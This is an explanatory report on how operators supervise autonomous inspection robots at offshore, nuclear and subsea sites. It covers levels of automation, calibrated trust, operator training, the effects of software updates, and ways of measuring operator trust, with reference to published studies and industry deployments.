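# Trust and supervision when autonomous inspection robots work beyond human reach

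## Inspection robots out of reach and the people who supervise them

An inspection robot is a ground, aerial or underwater robot that gathers data on the condition of a structure or plant. Energy companies, nuclear site owners and survey firms use these robots where sending a person is dangerous, slow or expensive, such as in the gas-handling parts of a refinery, in rooms that hold radioactive waste, or along pipelines hundreds of metres under the sea. The robot carries cameras, thermal imagers, microphones, gas detectors or sonar. The operator, who is responsible for the robot during a mission, may be in the next building or on another coast. Some operators steer the whole time, while others set a route, watch a screen and step in when something goes wrong.

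People still do most inspection rounds in the hazardous zones of oil, gas and chemical plants on foot, with protective clothing, a portable gas detector and an entry permit, according to *ANYbotics beginnt Auslieferung von ANYmal X*, a manufacturer's announcement in Moneycab. A robot that takes over the round keeps the technician away from the hazard, but then nobody is nearby to free it if it gets stuck on a stairwell or to notice that its lens has fogged. The operator has to detect such problems from the data the robot sends back.

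### A routine mission

Northern Lights is a plant on the west coast of Norway that receives liquid carbon dioxide and pipes it to a reservoir under the seabed. Nobody normally works on the site, and the control room is half an hour away. Equinor, the energy company that runs the plant, stationed a four-legged robot there, the ANYmal D made by the Swiss firm ANYbotics, mainly to measure carbon dioxide in the air and to save staff the drive. ANYbotics' own account, *ANYmal deployed at Northern Lights CCS Facility*, outlines how such a site uses a robot, and published descriptions of similar systems cover the rest of a typical inspection round.

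To plan an inspection, the team first maps the facility. The operator then picks inspection points on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant, and assigns a task to each, such as reading a gauge or photographing a flange. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (2021), a design study for offshore wind farms, lists the requirements for this stage as an operator who knows both the plant and the mission well, a reliable wireless link, and a self-check that the robot must pass before it leaves its base. The operator decides where the robot goes and whether it is suited to the conditions there.

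Once the robot sets off, it finds its position by comparing laser scans with its stored map, and it plans its own way around obstacles. The operator sees its status, battery charge, position and live video, and at Northern Lights can do this on a phone. On most rounds the operator has nothing to decide. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs of this kind as combining very high responsibility with very little to do. The operator still has to maintain situation awareness, which involves knowing what is happening around the robot, what it means and what will happen next.

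At each inspection point, the robot stops and takes its measurement. The four-legged robot in *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) photographs its surroundings in a full circle, and software selects frames and sends them to an AI model that interprets images. Other software puts the model's answers into a fixed format and checks them before anyone acts on them. A person then receives a label or a value with a picture attached and decides whether to accept it, knowing that a neatly formatted result can still be wrong.

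Exceptions come from the plant or from the robot. If the gas detector picks up a leak, the operator can take over and steer the robot towards the source. The manufacturer, ANYbotics, advertises this use in *ANYmal X monitors Ex-zones autonomously*. Problems with the robot itself tend to be more mundane. *Stop to Decide* (2026) reports 20 runs of a four-legged robot over a short inspection course, each lasting a little over a minute. The robot completed 18. On one failed run it found its guide line again too late near the last obstacle, and on the other it drifted and an operator had to intervene. With so few runs, the true success rate could lie anywhere between about 70% and 97%. An operator on a test course is only a few steps from the robot, but at an unmanned plant the operator must recover it by video or send someone out. When the battery runs low, the robot in the wind-farm study drops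 objectives from its plan so that it can get home, because it would otherwise be stranded with its mission unfinished.

Back at its base, the robot hands over its findings with times, locations and source images. The *Harness Robotic OS* software compiles them into a report and forwards it to staff, who review it by hand and issue work orders. The software keeps their corrections on file. The last decision of the mission is therefore about the plant, namely whether a warm bearing or a faint hiss calls for a repair, a second look or no action.

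### What makes a place remote

A site half an hour away by car is only mildly remote. Here, a place is remote when people cannot reach the robot quickly, communications are poor, latency (the delay between a command, the robot's action and the feedback the operator sees) is high, and recovering a failed robot is expensive. Offshore platforms, nuclear cells and the seabed have these problems to different degrees.

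On an offshore platform the main obstacles are travel and explosive gas. A technician may need a helicopter, a boat and decent weather to get there. Communications can be good, since an owner can install a private mobile network. *Communication Architecture for Autonomous Power-to-X Platforms* (2025) describes a plan to do this on an unmanned platform, where a robot dog walks routes through set waypoints over 5G and an employee onshore takes the controls for special tasks. The gas is a harder problem, because a spark or a hot surface on the robot could ignite it. Robots for these areas need heavy protection, and 中村 (2026), in *危険な現場へ、AIを連れていくには*, notes that staff must still charge one model outside the hazardous zone. If its battery runs out inside the zone, someone has to carry it out.

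Radiation keeps people out of a nuclear cell even when the operator is only metres away. *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites* (2017) puts it at many sieverts per hour in the worst places, and a few sieverts received in a short time can kill. Radiation also damages semiconductors, so the robot grows less reliable the longer it stays. Old facilities are often documented only in historic reports, so the operator has to plan from a map that may be wrong. Thick walls block radio, and *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) reports that Germany's nuclear emergency service drives a relay station into the building on a heavy tracked robot to extend the reach of its control room. Recovering a robot can be a separate task, because anything it touches may contaminate it. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes robots that wear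 a protective sleeve inside sealed gloveboxes for this reason. Chemical sites pose similar problems. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) recounts an industrial emergency in which a fire brigade broke off an indoor drone flight for lack of signal and the ground robot needed decontamination afterwards.

The seabed is the worst of these places for communication. Radio barely travels through seawater, so a vehicle without a cable depends on sound. *Challenges, Threats, Security Issues and New Trends of Underwater Wireless Sensor Networks* gives maximum data rates of about 10 kilobits per second at long range, 50 at medium range and somewhat over 100 at short range. At 10 kilobits per second, a one-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to send. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres per second, so a command takes two seconds to reach a vehicle three kilometres away, and the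 reply takes another two. The link also suffers echoes, bit errors and temporary dropouts, as *An Optimized, Data Distribution Service-Based Solution for Reliable Data Exchange* explains. Operators therefore don't steer by live video over such a link. A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) avoids these problems by using a cable, but it needs a support vessel. *A Survey of Modern Data Acquisition and Analysis Systems* describes how the cable carries power, data and control signals from that vessel.

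These differences decide what a robot should do when it loses its operator. Engineers look for a safe state, such as stopped or docked, in which the robot can wait without causing harm. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, collected several examples for a workshop with British regulators. An underwater robot that inspects pier piles returns to the surface when its battery runs low or a fault occurs. A drone flies back or lands at once. Neither response works everywhere. The lake trials in *Multi-robot coordination for underwater Mothership–Passenger systems* allowed easy recovery, so they don't show how the vehicles would cope under ice, where they cannot surface. In MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, the marine survey company Ocean Infinity concludes that companies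 have to design recovery in advance. Ocean Infinity sells such operations, but here it acknowledges an extra burden they impose.

### Teleoperation, supervisory control and levels of automation

Much of the vocabulary for sharing work between operator and robot comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and what computers might add. In teleoperation, a person continuously controls a robot from a distance through its sensors. In supervisory control, the robot runs its own control loops while a person sets its goals, watches it, and intervenes when needed.

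Suppose an underwater arm has to remove a nut. Under teleoperation, the operator controls every turn by hand. Under supervisory control, the operator places the gripper on the nut and starts a routine in which the arm turns the nut half a revolution, pulls gently, measures the force, and repeats these steps if the nut is still stuck. When the nut comes free, the routine ends and control returns to the operator. Supervisory control tolerates a slow link much better because the arm itself makes the rapid adjustments of movement to force.

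Sheridan and Verplank also defined a ten-level scale for dividing work between human and computer. At level 1 the human performs the whole task. As worded in slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, the computer offers options at level 2, suggests one at level 3, and at level 4 selects an action that the human may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the human, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it works without human supervision.

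The scale is still widely used, but it fits inspection robots imperfectly because one robot can operate at several levels at once. On the Northern Lights round, the robot places its feet without supervision, changes its path and reports the change afterwards, and leaves the response to a gas leak entirely to the operator. Abeywickrama and colleagues list the need to identify the level of automation for each function of the system among the challenges raised at their workshop. More automation also often leaves human control intact or increases it, although a single scale implies that it always reduces it. An ROV that holds its position against the current by itself, for example, gives its pilot more control over the camera.

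Many systems let the division of control between robot and operator change during a mission, which researchers call variable autonomy. Pilots in Stavanger supervise Hydrone-R, an underwater drone of the Italian contractor Saipem, and can either command it directly or upload a mission for it to carry out alone (Ocean Energy Resources, 2024). Each switch is a handover, a transfer of control between robot and operator or between two operators.

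### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An operator who cannot go and look must decide how much to trust the robot. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, here the robot, will help achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, trust guides what people do when a system is too complex, or its situations too unforeseen, to understand completely. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the robot will actually behave as expected, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Reliance is what the operator does, such as letting the robot act on its own or accepting its output without checking. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness for the current task and conditions.

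An inspection robot might read a pressure gauge correctly 98% of the time in good light but only 70% of the time in steam. An operator who expects 98% accuracy in both conditions has calibrated trust in good light but overtrusts the robot in steam, and will file wrong readings without checking them. An operator who expects 70% in both undertrusts the robot in good light, and may send a technician into the hazardous area to check readings that were correct. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes the same two errors in automated driving. Distrustful drivers keep the wheel when the automation would drive more safely, and overtrusting drivers endanger themselves and others.

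Operators may also rely on a robot more or less than they trust it. An operator alone on a night shift may doubt a reading but accept it because there is nobody to send to check it. Another may trust the robot fully and still check every value because site rules require it. Anyone predicting their behaviour from a trust questionnaire would be wrong about both. Lee and See use "misuse" for inappropriate reliance and "disuse" for rejecting a capable system, and they add that reliance is usually a matter of degree. For example, an operator might accept routine readings and check only those near an alarm limit.

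Trustworthiness needs its own evidence. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what people need in its real conditions of use. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a case that shows the difference. A wheeled robot inspects a room of radioactive material while a separate software agent, called a runtime monitor, checks its behaviour against safety rules and corrects violations. The designers verify the monitor with mathematical methods, but the mission also assumes that radiation in the room stays stable. If radiation rises, the monitor may still meet its specification while the robot fails. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to make such assumptions explicit.

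### Where deployment stands in late 2026

Several kinds of inspection robot are now moving out of trials, though most public information about them comes from the companies that sell or run them. On 27 October 2026, ANYbotics announced the first customer deliveries of ANYmal X, its walking robot for places where explosive gas is likely. MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026) names Equinor and the ingredients maker DSM-Firmenich among the first customers. Nitrogen-filled chambers enclose the robot's electronics, flameproof housings surround the battery and the twelve leg actuators, and conductive feet drain static charge. The robot is not for areas with a risk of hydrogen, acetylene or dust explosions.

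Wessling (2022) reported in *ANYbotics opens commercial orders for ANYmal quadruped* that the company had more than 500 reservations in September 2022 and planned to start deliveries in mid-2023. The robot arrived late. ANYbotics says its partners have since tested it on hundreds of missions. The company also cites more than 120,000 autonomous inspections a month, but its existing robots perform those, in the power, metals and materials industries. That number does not show how often a person had to step in, which is the figure that matters most for supervision.

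Nuclear sites are moving more slowly. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes one programme at the large British site, from a three-day trial in 2021 to a first deployment in a highly radioactive area in 2023/24. In 2025 operators teleoperated a Boston Dynamics Spot robot from outside the site boundary, which the company counts as a first for the British nuclear sector. It now intends to make the robots part of routine work.

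Some underwater vehicles stay down for months. Saipem's Hydrone-R is stationed at a depth of about 330 metres at the Njord field off Norway, where it completed a record 240-day stay in January 2025, according to Offshore's *Saipem and Equinor complete record-breaking autonomous mission* (2025). Saipem claims a total of more than 500 days under water and hundreds of missions without a support vessel. The 500 days include remotely operated missions, so they measure endurance at least as much as autonomy. Saipem also says that the drone helped bring a well into service at the end of 2025 in waves of up to 12.5 metres, when no conventional work-class ROV could have operated.

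Staff in onshore control rooms are taking over some of the work that crews used to lead at sea. In May 2026 DeepOcean (2026) announced its first subsea intervention led from land, at the Idun Nord field in the Norwegian Sea. Staff in Haugesund managed the job and a work-class ROV, while the vessel's crew ran a second ROV on site. Ocean Energy Resources' *Advanced subsea operation without sending personnel offshore* (2026) presents this as a two-week job finished in one working day. DeepOcean makes the more modest claim that a supervisor and an engineer might have had to spend 14 days on board for work that took one 12-hour shift. The saving is in their travel and waiting, and there was still a crewed vessel above the well. The industry expects to need such vessels for years. *Offshore* reports that the contractor DOF will have four new ones built for operations in Brazil from 2030, each with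 room for up to 58 people and two work ROVs.

People who work on inspection robots disagree about how to make them safe to use beyond human reach. Some think an operator should keep control and know the machine. Others would measure the operator's trust and adjust it to match what the robot can actually do. A third group wants engineers to verify the robot's behaviour before anyone depends on it. Many researchers and engineers hold some mixture of these views.

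## The view that operators should keep control and know the machine

Some engineers and many working operators think that trust in a robot should come from knowing how it works and from long practice with it, and that the operator should always be able to take over. Their case is strongest for missions that go wrong, because designers cannot foresee everything a robot will meet at a site nobody visits. When the robot behaves oddly, an operator who understands it can work out a cause, such as an overheating motor or a camera knocked out of line, and judge whether to carry on. The operator can also use this knowledge to decide beforehand which jobs the robot should not attempt. Trust based on such knowledge and practice should match the robot's actual abilities fairly closely.

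Without that preparation, operators have to learn during the emergency. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, people in protective clothing, with minimal training, had to work out how to get robots through doors, over rubble and up stairs, as Chiou, Talha and Stolkin recall in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023).

### What expert operators ask for

The best evidence for this view comes from people who operate robot arms remotely for a living. For *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 of them: four from nuclear maintenance and decommissioning, three from underwater work, three from bomb disposal, and three surgeons. The interviews lasted 47 minutes on average and covered what gives operators confidence in their systems, what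 delays they tolerate and when they would let the machine take the lead.

The researchers sorted the answers into requirements and judged from context how strongly each person wanted each one. A "must have" earned 3 points, a "should have" 2, a "could have" 1 and a "will not have" minus 3. They added up the points for each requirement and divided by the number of people interviewed, so anyone who never raised it counted as zero. They called a requirement mandatory if its average was above 2.

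| Requirement | Score across all 13 interviews |
|---|---|
| Engineering understanding of what the system can and cannot do | 2.54 |
| Testing in software, then on a mock-up, then on site | 1.85 |
| Several camera views, fixed and movable | 1.77 |
| Health monitoring that warns of faults and explains them | 1.77 |
| Many hours on the particular system, with few faults | 1.54 |
| Fail-safe modes for situations beyond the system's capabilities | 1.46 |
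| Touch or force feedback in systems with a delay | 0.00 |
| Virtual-reality headset | −0.46 |
| Control through a virtual scene | −0.54 |

Only engineering understanding passed the threshold for being mandatory. Eleven of the 13 people treated it as mandatory, although the three surgeons among them meant something weaker: they wanted to know what their robot does and where it falls short, but left its inner workings to the supplier, whose engineer is often present during an operation. Without the surgeons, the score would be 2.4 and would still pass.

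The scores at the bottom of the table are much less reliable. Two nuclear operators account for the headset's entire negative score, and control through a virtual scene drew three objections and one vote in favour. But three of the four nuclear operators wanted a virtual view for planning and for large arm movements.

Those operators divide their work by whether the arm is touching anything. They accept automated moves through free space because the cell is well mapped, its contents stay fixed, and a colleague has reviewed each programmed path and cleared it as safe. A correct path is enough to get the arm to its destination, but once the arm touches something, the outcome depends on forces that nobody can check in advance. One operator gave the example of screwing in a nut, where a person has to feel at the start whether the threads have crossed. An arm repeating a correct programmed motion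 could still ruin the thread.

Operators tolerated less delay when a mistake would be more serious. The nuclear operators and surgeons notice no delay in their own systems, and some would refuse to work with any. Bomb-disposal operators accept a second or two when they have to use a wireless link. One underwater team got used to a two-second delay caused by a fault and went on replacing components and joining connectors. Another underwater operator uses an acoustic link, where the delay can reach a minute, only to check the vehicle's condition and send general commands.

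Louca and colleagues also asked how quickly operators have to respond, and the answers ranged from zero to three seconds. A bomb-disposal operator has less than a second to notice the gripper slipping off a car door. An underwater operator has two or three seconds to press the emergency stop during an automated procedure. The researchers conclude that direct control is acceptable as long as the signal's round trip takes no longer than the most urgent action allows. The four-second round trip to a vehicle three kilometres away on an acoustic link is too long, so operators can keep only supervisory control of such a vehicle.

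These findings all concern arms under direct control, so applying them to autonomous inspection is an inference, though it seems partly reasonable. An inspection round is mostly movement without handling anything, which the nuclear operators would hand over, while pressing an ultrasonic probe against a weld is closer to the work they would keep. But their confidence in handing over movement rested on working in a tightly controlled cell, and a storm-damaged platform is not a controlled environment. The study also records what operators believe they need, and people who have spent years learning a machine may overrate that knowledge. Louca and colleagues interviewed no developers or managers, and they say experiments still have to show whether meeting these requirements makes a system more trustworthy.

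### Mine rescuers and the robots that failed

Mine rescuers, who would use robots to explore ahead of their teams, are if anything more insistent on control. Bakzadeh, Alhaj-Bedar and colleagues interviewed ten experts for *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026). Seven had worked in a real mine emergency, which only about 15% of certified rescuers ever do. One said that even a one per cent failure rate was unacceptable. Another would keep control of the robot's actions "unless I'm desperate", and a third expert would accept data from the robot but not decisions. Several said that successful trials or missions could change their minds.

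Few of the rescuers asked to steer the whole time, though. Some preferred to give the robot a destination and get updates every 10 to 15 minutes, which would leave them time to think and plan. One listed discoveries that should make the robot return immediately, such as a fire or a person. These rescuers seem willing to let a robot act alone within limits they have set.

Bakzadeh and colleagues connect the distrust with failures in past disasters, which they take from the literature and not from the interviews:

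- At the Sago mine in the United States in 2006, a Wolverine robot tangled its cable and lost power within the first 40 feet.
- At Crandall Canyon in Utah in 2007, dust interfered with a robot's sensors and the ground was unstable. Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse* reported that the robot had got no more than seven feet from its point of entry.
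- At Beaconsfield in Australia in 2006, the tunnels were too tight and irregular for rescuers to use their robot at all.
- In trials of a robot called Numbat, poor light and unfamiliar ground overloaded the operator, and the mission failed.

Bakzadeh and colleagues wrongly say that the Sago robot came from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR). CRASAR's *Soma Turkey Mine Disasters* (2014) and Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher's *Robotics Technology in Mine Disaster Reconnaissance, Rescue and Recovery* (2018) both give the owner of the robot, a V2 Wolverine, as the US Mine Safety and Health Administration. Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher add that its fibre-optic cable breaks easily if it catches on debris or falls under the tracks, and that the robot has had "varying levels of success" in emergencies. Mines are unusually hard on robots. By CRASAR's count, robots were on site but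 unusable at four disasters between 2001 and 2013, three of them in underground mines.

The Wolverine is a remotely controlled machine, so its loss at Sago is not evidence against autonomy. It is better evidence of the limits of operator control, since an operator with full authority over a robot can do nothing once the cable has failed. Bakzadeh and colleagues also note that one person could not drive the Wolverine and track its position at the same time. Full manual control used up the attention the operator needed for situation awareness.

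### Does training help?

If knowledge and practice matter this much, better training should produce better supervisors. Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) tested one training method in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*. Their 66 subjects, mostly young adults, each supervised two simulated self-driving ground vehicles. Subjects had to take over driving when a vehicle stopped and signalled for help, and correct a vehicle when it flagged the wrong object. Between two missions, an experimenter reviewed parts of the first with each subject. One group watched a replay in the spectator interface, which overlaid the vehicle's state, the hazards and the subject's own control inputs. Another group watched a plain screen recording, and a third only heard a spoken account.

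Average performance scores rose from 8.7 to 10.4 after the review, and situation awareness rose from 22 to 24 points out of 30, which was borderline significant. The type of review made no significant difference. Performance improved by 24% with the interface, 16% with the recording and 20% with talk alone. Among subjects who started with below-average awareness, the interface group gained the most, but that difference was not significant either.

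Dallas and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without a review, so the subjects may have improved simply because they were doing the task a second time. That would still support the case for practice. But a plant owner has little reason to buy replay software on this evidence, since a conversation did about as well.

### Variable autonomy

People who want operators to keep control can still let a robot do a good deal alone, usually through variable autonomy. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes a form in which a single robot switches between set levels, from pure teleoperation to full autonomy. A robot might walk a clear corridor alone, hand control to the operator at a damaged stair, and take it back at the top. Designers differ on who should trigger the switch. A white paper from RAIN, a British nuclear robotics programme,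 recommends keeping remote control as a backup.

*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* describes a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe that shows why operators might want the help. Robotics researchers trained as operators with Germany's nuclear emergency service, whose robots had no autonomous functions. In the main mission, the trainee drove a tracked robot to a mock-up of a contaminated room, opened the door with a wire loop on the robot's arm, and drove it up a ramp at the sill. Inside, the trainee had to find an object the size of an AA battery and put it in a shielded container. A second robot followed to give an outside view of the first.

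Three trainees did this in about 65 minutes each, and two of them needed guidance from a team member standing near the robot as a safety spotter, where nobody could stand in a real radiation accident. The researchers attributed these difficulties to the strain of steering while trying to understand the scene through narrow, lagging camera views. They recommended variable autonomy, and the service's professional operators also said they would prefer to introduce autonomy gradually. This early field exercise supports the idea but did not test it. The trainees were also new to the robot, so their difficulties may have come as much from short training as from teleoperation.

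Chiou and colleagues tested variable autonomy in simulation. After 20 to 25 minutes of training, 20 people took a wheeled robot through a search-and-rescue course and back five times. They could drive with a joystick or click a destination on a map and let the robot navigate there on its own. During each run, the experimenters degraded the robot's laser readings for 30 seconds and, at another point, distracted the operator with a puzzle.

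By the fifth run people were about ten seconds faster, at roughly 281 seconds, but an experienced operator took only 272 or 273, so more than an hour of practice had not brought them to their best. The few collisions all happened under manual control, which counts against the view that manual control is always safer, although people may have taken the joystick at the most difficult moments. The experienced operator left the robot in autonomous mode about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the others. That is only one person, but it would fit the idea that knowing a machine includes knowing when to take over from it.

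### When an update changes the machine

The main objection to this view is that the operator's knowledge can go out of date. An arm's gearbox will behave much the same next year as it does today, but software that has learned its behaviour from data may make different mistakes after every update, and the operator may get no sign of what they are.

This can affect much of a machine, as it does with Spot, the four-legged robot that Sellafield has used. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that the company uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to help control the robot's walking. On 8 April 2026 Boston Dynamics (2026) moved every customer of AIVI-Learning, its AI inspection service, to a model based on Google's Gemini. Six days later Google DeepMind (2026) released a Gemini robotics model with a new ability to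 read gauges, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* has since shown a successor directing Spot. An operator who had learned which images the inspection software tended to misjudge may have had to learn this again after the April change.

An update can make a team perform worse even when the new software is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, had online workers label objects as defective or sound with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. To make money, workers had to learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares, and give up the chance of a reward on those objects in return for a perfect check. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's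 accuracy to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than teams that had kept the old AI, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose a model reads 80 of 100 gauges correctly and its replacement reads 85. If the replacement fixes 15 old errors but misreads 10 gauges that the old model read correctly, its compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The operator has no reason to check those ten. In one of the researchers' tests, on predicting hospital deaths, retraining on more data improved the model but left compatibility at only 40%. Penalizing new errors during training raised the score, at first with little loss of accuracy.

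Operators could in principle spot a bad update, but people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct a simple game-playing agent and then judge whether the updated version was better. Participants judged more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in a situation where the two versions' results differed most, especially when the agent had got worse. A supplier could show operators the same kind of comparison, but choosing the situation requires a way to score both versions, which is harder in a plant than in a game.

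Engineers can also keep bad updates off the robot. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), new software runs on trial while the old version stays ready as a fallback. The system checks each skill separately, since the fallback may be the only reason a task succeeded. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a gate rejected all twelve deliberately damaged versions, but the researchers had made the damage large enough that the gate was almost certain to catch it. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that better average results across a fleet can hide worse results on robots with one version of a gripper. An operator therefore needs results for the particular machine on site.

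These checks protect the robot's performance, but they do not restore the operator's knowledge. If trust depends on many hours with a particular system, as Louca and colleagues' operators say, operators need some of those hours after each major update. Even then, nobody can understand a large neural network the way a technician understands a robotic arm. The plant operator's position is then more like that of the surgeons, who trust the supplier's expertise and consider accredited safety checks essential. But the surgeons can often turn to an engineer in the same room.

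## The view that trust should be measured and adjusted

Lee and See argued that trust guides operators who cannot follow what a robot's software does. If so, trust may need managing. Some researchers would estimate it during the mission, compare it with what the robot can do, and correct any mismatch before it leads to a missed fault or an idle robot.

The case for measuring and adjusting trust starts from how quickly it can change. If a robot misreads three gauges in a cloud of steam, the operator may go on doubting its readings long after it has walked back into clear air. After two hundred faultless rounds, the same operator may have stopped opening the photographs. An estimate of trust that updates every minute might reveal both problems, which a questionnaire at the start of the job would miss.

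Low trust is sometimes justified. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe SWORD, a military robot sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they doubted that it would act safely. They may well have been right, so measuring trust is only useful if we also measure how safely and reliably the robot behaves.

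### From Muir to the first meta-analysis

The idea that trust might shape how people treat machines, as it shapes how they treat one another, goes back to the 1970s. In the late 1980s Bonnie Muir turned it into a model, which she and Moray then tested on people running a simulated industrial process. Operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, but worked by hand when they distrusted it. According to *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey of trust models by Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), Lee and Moray built on Muir's approach by looking for the variables that raise or lower trust. Lee and See's 2004 review then set the aim that most later researchers have adopted, which is appropriate trust, even when that means less trust.

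Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of studies on trust in robots. They found 29 empirical studies and could use 10 that reported correlations and 11 that reported experiments. The average correlation between the factors studied and trust was 0.26. In the experiments, changing a factor changed trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

Trust was more strongly related to the robot than to the person or the setting. The robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarm rate, correlated with trust at 0.34, and all robot-related factors together at 0.24. The correlations for the setting (0.11) and the person's characteristics (0.09) were not distinguishable from zero. Hancock and colleagues warn that these results come from few studies and may change. *A Meta-Analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* similarly concludes that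 research should concentrate on robot performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be.

The correlation of 0.34 is encouraging for anyone who wants trust to follow ability, but it means that performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. A site manager therefore cannot infer an operator's trust from a log of the robot's successes and failures, and has to measure it directly.

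### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask the operator. Researchers commonly use a 14-item scale for trust in robots, a 12-item checklist for trust in automation, or a single slider. Questionnaires ask about trust directly, but they interrupt the work and measure trust only at one moment. For this reason, Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, would keep pop-up surveys out of real high-risk missions. People also use the scales differently. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025), ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed objects with either 90% or 30% accuracy. All of them experienced both levels, yet their median trust ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bales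 and colleagues do not treat the ratings as comparable between people. A rating of 0.8 also doesn't mean that the operator expects the robot to be right 80% of the time, so it is hard to say whether the rating is too high.

Recording operators' behaviour takes no extra effort from them. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists several useful signs of trust, including how often people hand a task to the automation, follow its prompts or override it, and how fast they respond. For an inspection robot, the control software could log how often the operator opens the source image before accepting a reading. However, people also do these things for reasons besides trust, such as site rules.

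Sensors that record heart rate, breathing, sweat, brain activity or eye movements could measure trust continuously without interrupting the operator. Ranes and colleagues left these signals out of their study because the suitable ones reflect arousal, which they consider closer to stress than to trust. A gas alarm, for example, would presumably raise an operator's heart rate whether or not the operator trusted the robot.

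Eye tracking may be the easiest of these methods to fit into a control room, since a tracker can sit below the screen. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, used one to sort people into overtrust, undertrust and calibrated trust while they judged alarms from a simulated system. The system had four reliability levels between 50% and 90%, and participants knew which one applied. The researchers report that the method worked well, but they analysed only ten people. Participants filled in a trust scale only after every six decisions, and a mathematical model estimated the values in between, so the eye-tracking software was trained partly on those estimates.

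Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) combined the most methods in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*. On each of four days, 12 participants came to the laboratory and supervised a different simulated system, which examined satellite data and reported whether it showed troop movements. Two of the systems were right 67% of the time and the other two 84%. Participants could open the images to check the system's answer, or ignore it and work on a second task. The task paused every 45 seconds for a slider rating, producing 2,304 ratings. Six kinds of sensor ran throughout, and the software recorded clicks.

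The researchers fitted a linear model that estimated each rating from an average of about 320 predictors. They tested it on one trial held back from the six in every session, and it reached an average Q-squared of 0.64, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating. The typical error was 13% of the slider's length.

That is a good result for a quantity that is difficult to predict, but the test was fairly easy. For each trial it predicted, the model had already been trained on five others with the same person and the same system on the same day. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, so part of the score may come from identifying the participant. Rindfuss and colleagues report that prediction gets worse when they hold back all of one person's data, though they give no figure. The candidate predictors also included a slider rating,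 given after each trial, of how much the participant had relied on the system, which a live monitor would not have in time. An inspection company could not expect a usable estimate from such a model for a new operator. Rindfuss and colleagues also say that nobody could realistically wear all six sensors at work.

The model did worst on people whose trust changed most sharply between ratings. Bales and colleagues, who built a separate model for each student to estimate trust from brain signals alone, also had the least success with people who reported frequent, large changes. This is a serious practical problem because monitoring matters most when an operator's trust has just fallen or risen sharply.

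### Quick to lose, slow to gain

Even a perfect measurement would describe only current trust, and adjusting trust also requires some idea of how the robot's next actions will affect it. People often lose trust in a machine faster than they gain it, and a small calculation shows why this matters.

In an invented example, each correct reading adds 2 points to an operator's trust and each wrong one removes 10. If the robot is right a fraction *p* of the time, the average change per reading is 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 10. Trust rises on average only when *p* is above 10/12, or about 83.3%.

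This threshold depends only on the operator's reactions, regardless of how reliable the robot needs to be for the job. A robot that is right 80% of the time loses 40 points of trust per hundred readings, even on a rough first survey that needs only 75%. One that is right 90% of the time gains 80 points per hundred readings, even on a valve where the plant needs 99%. More practice would make both errors worse, which is a problem for the view that long experience calibrates trust by itself.

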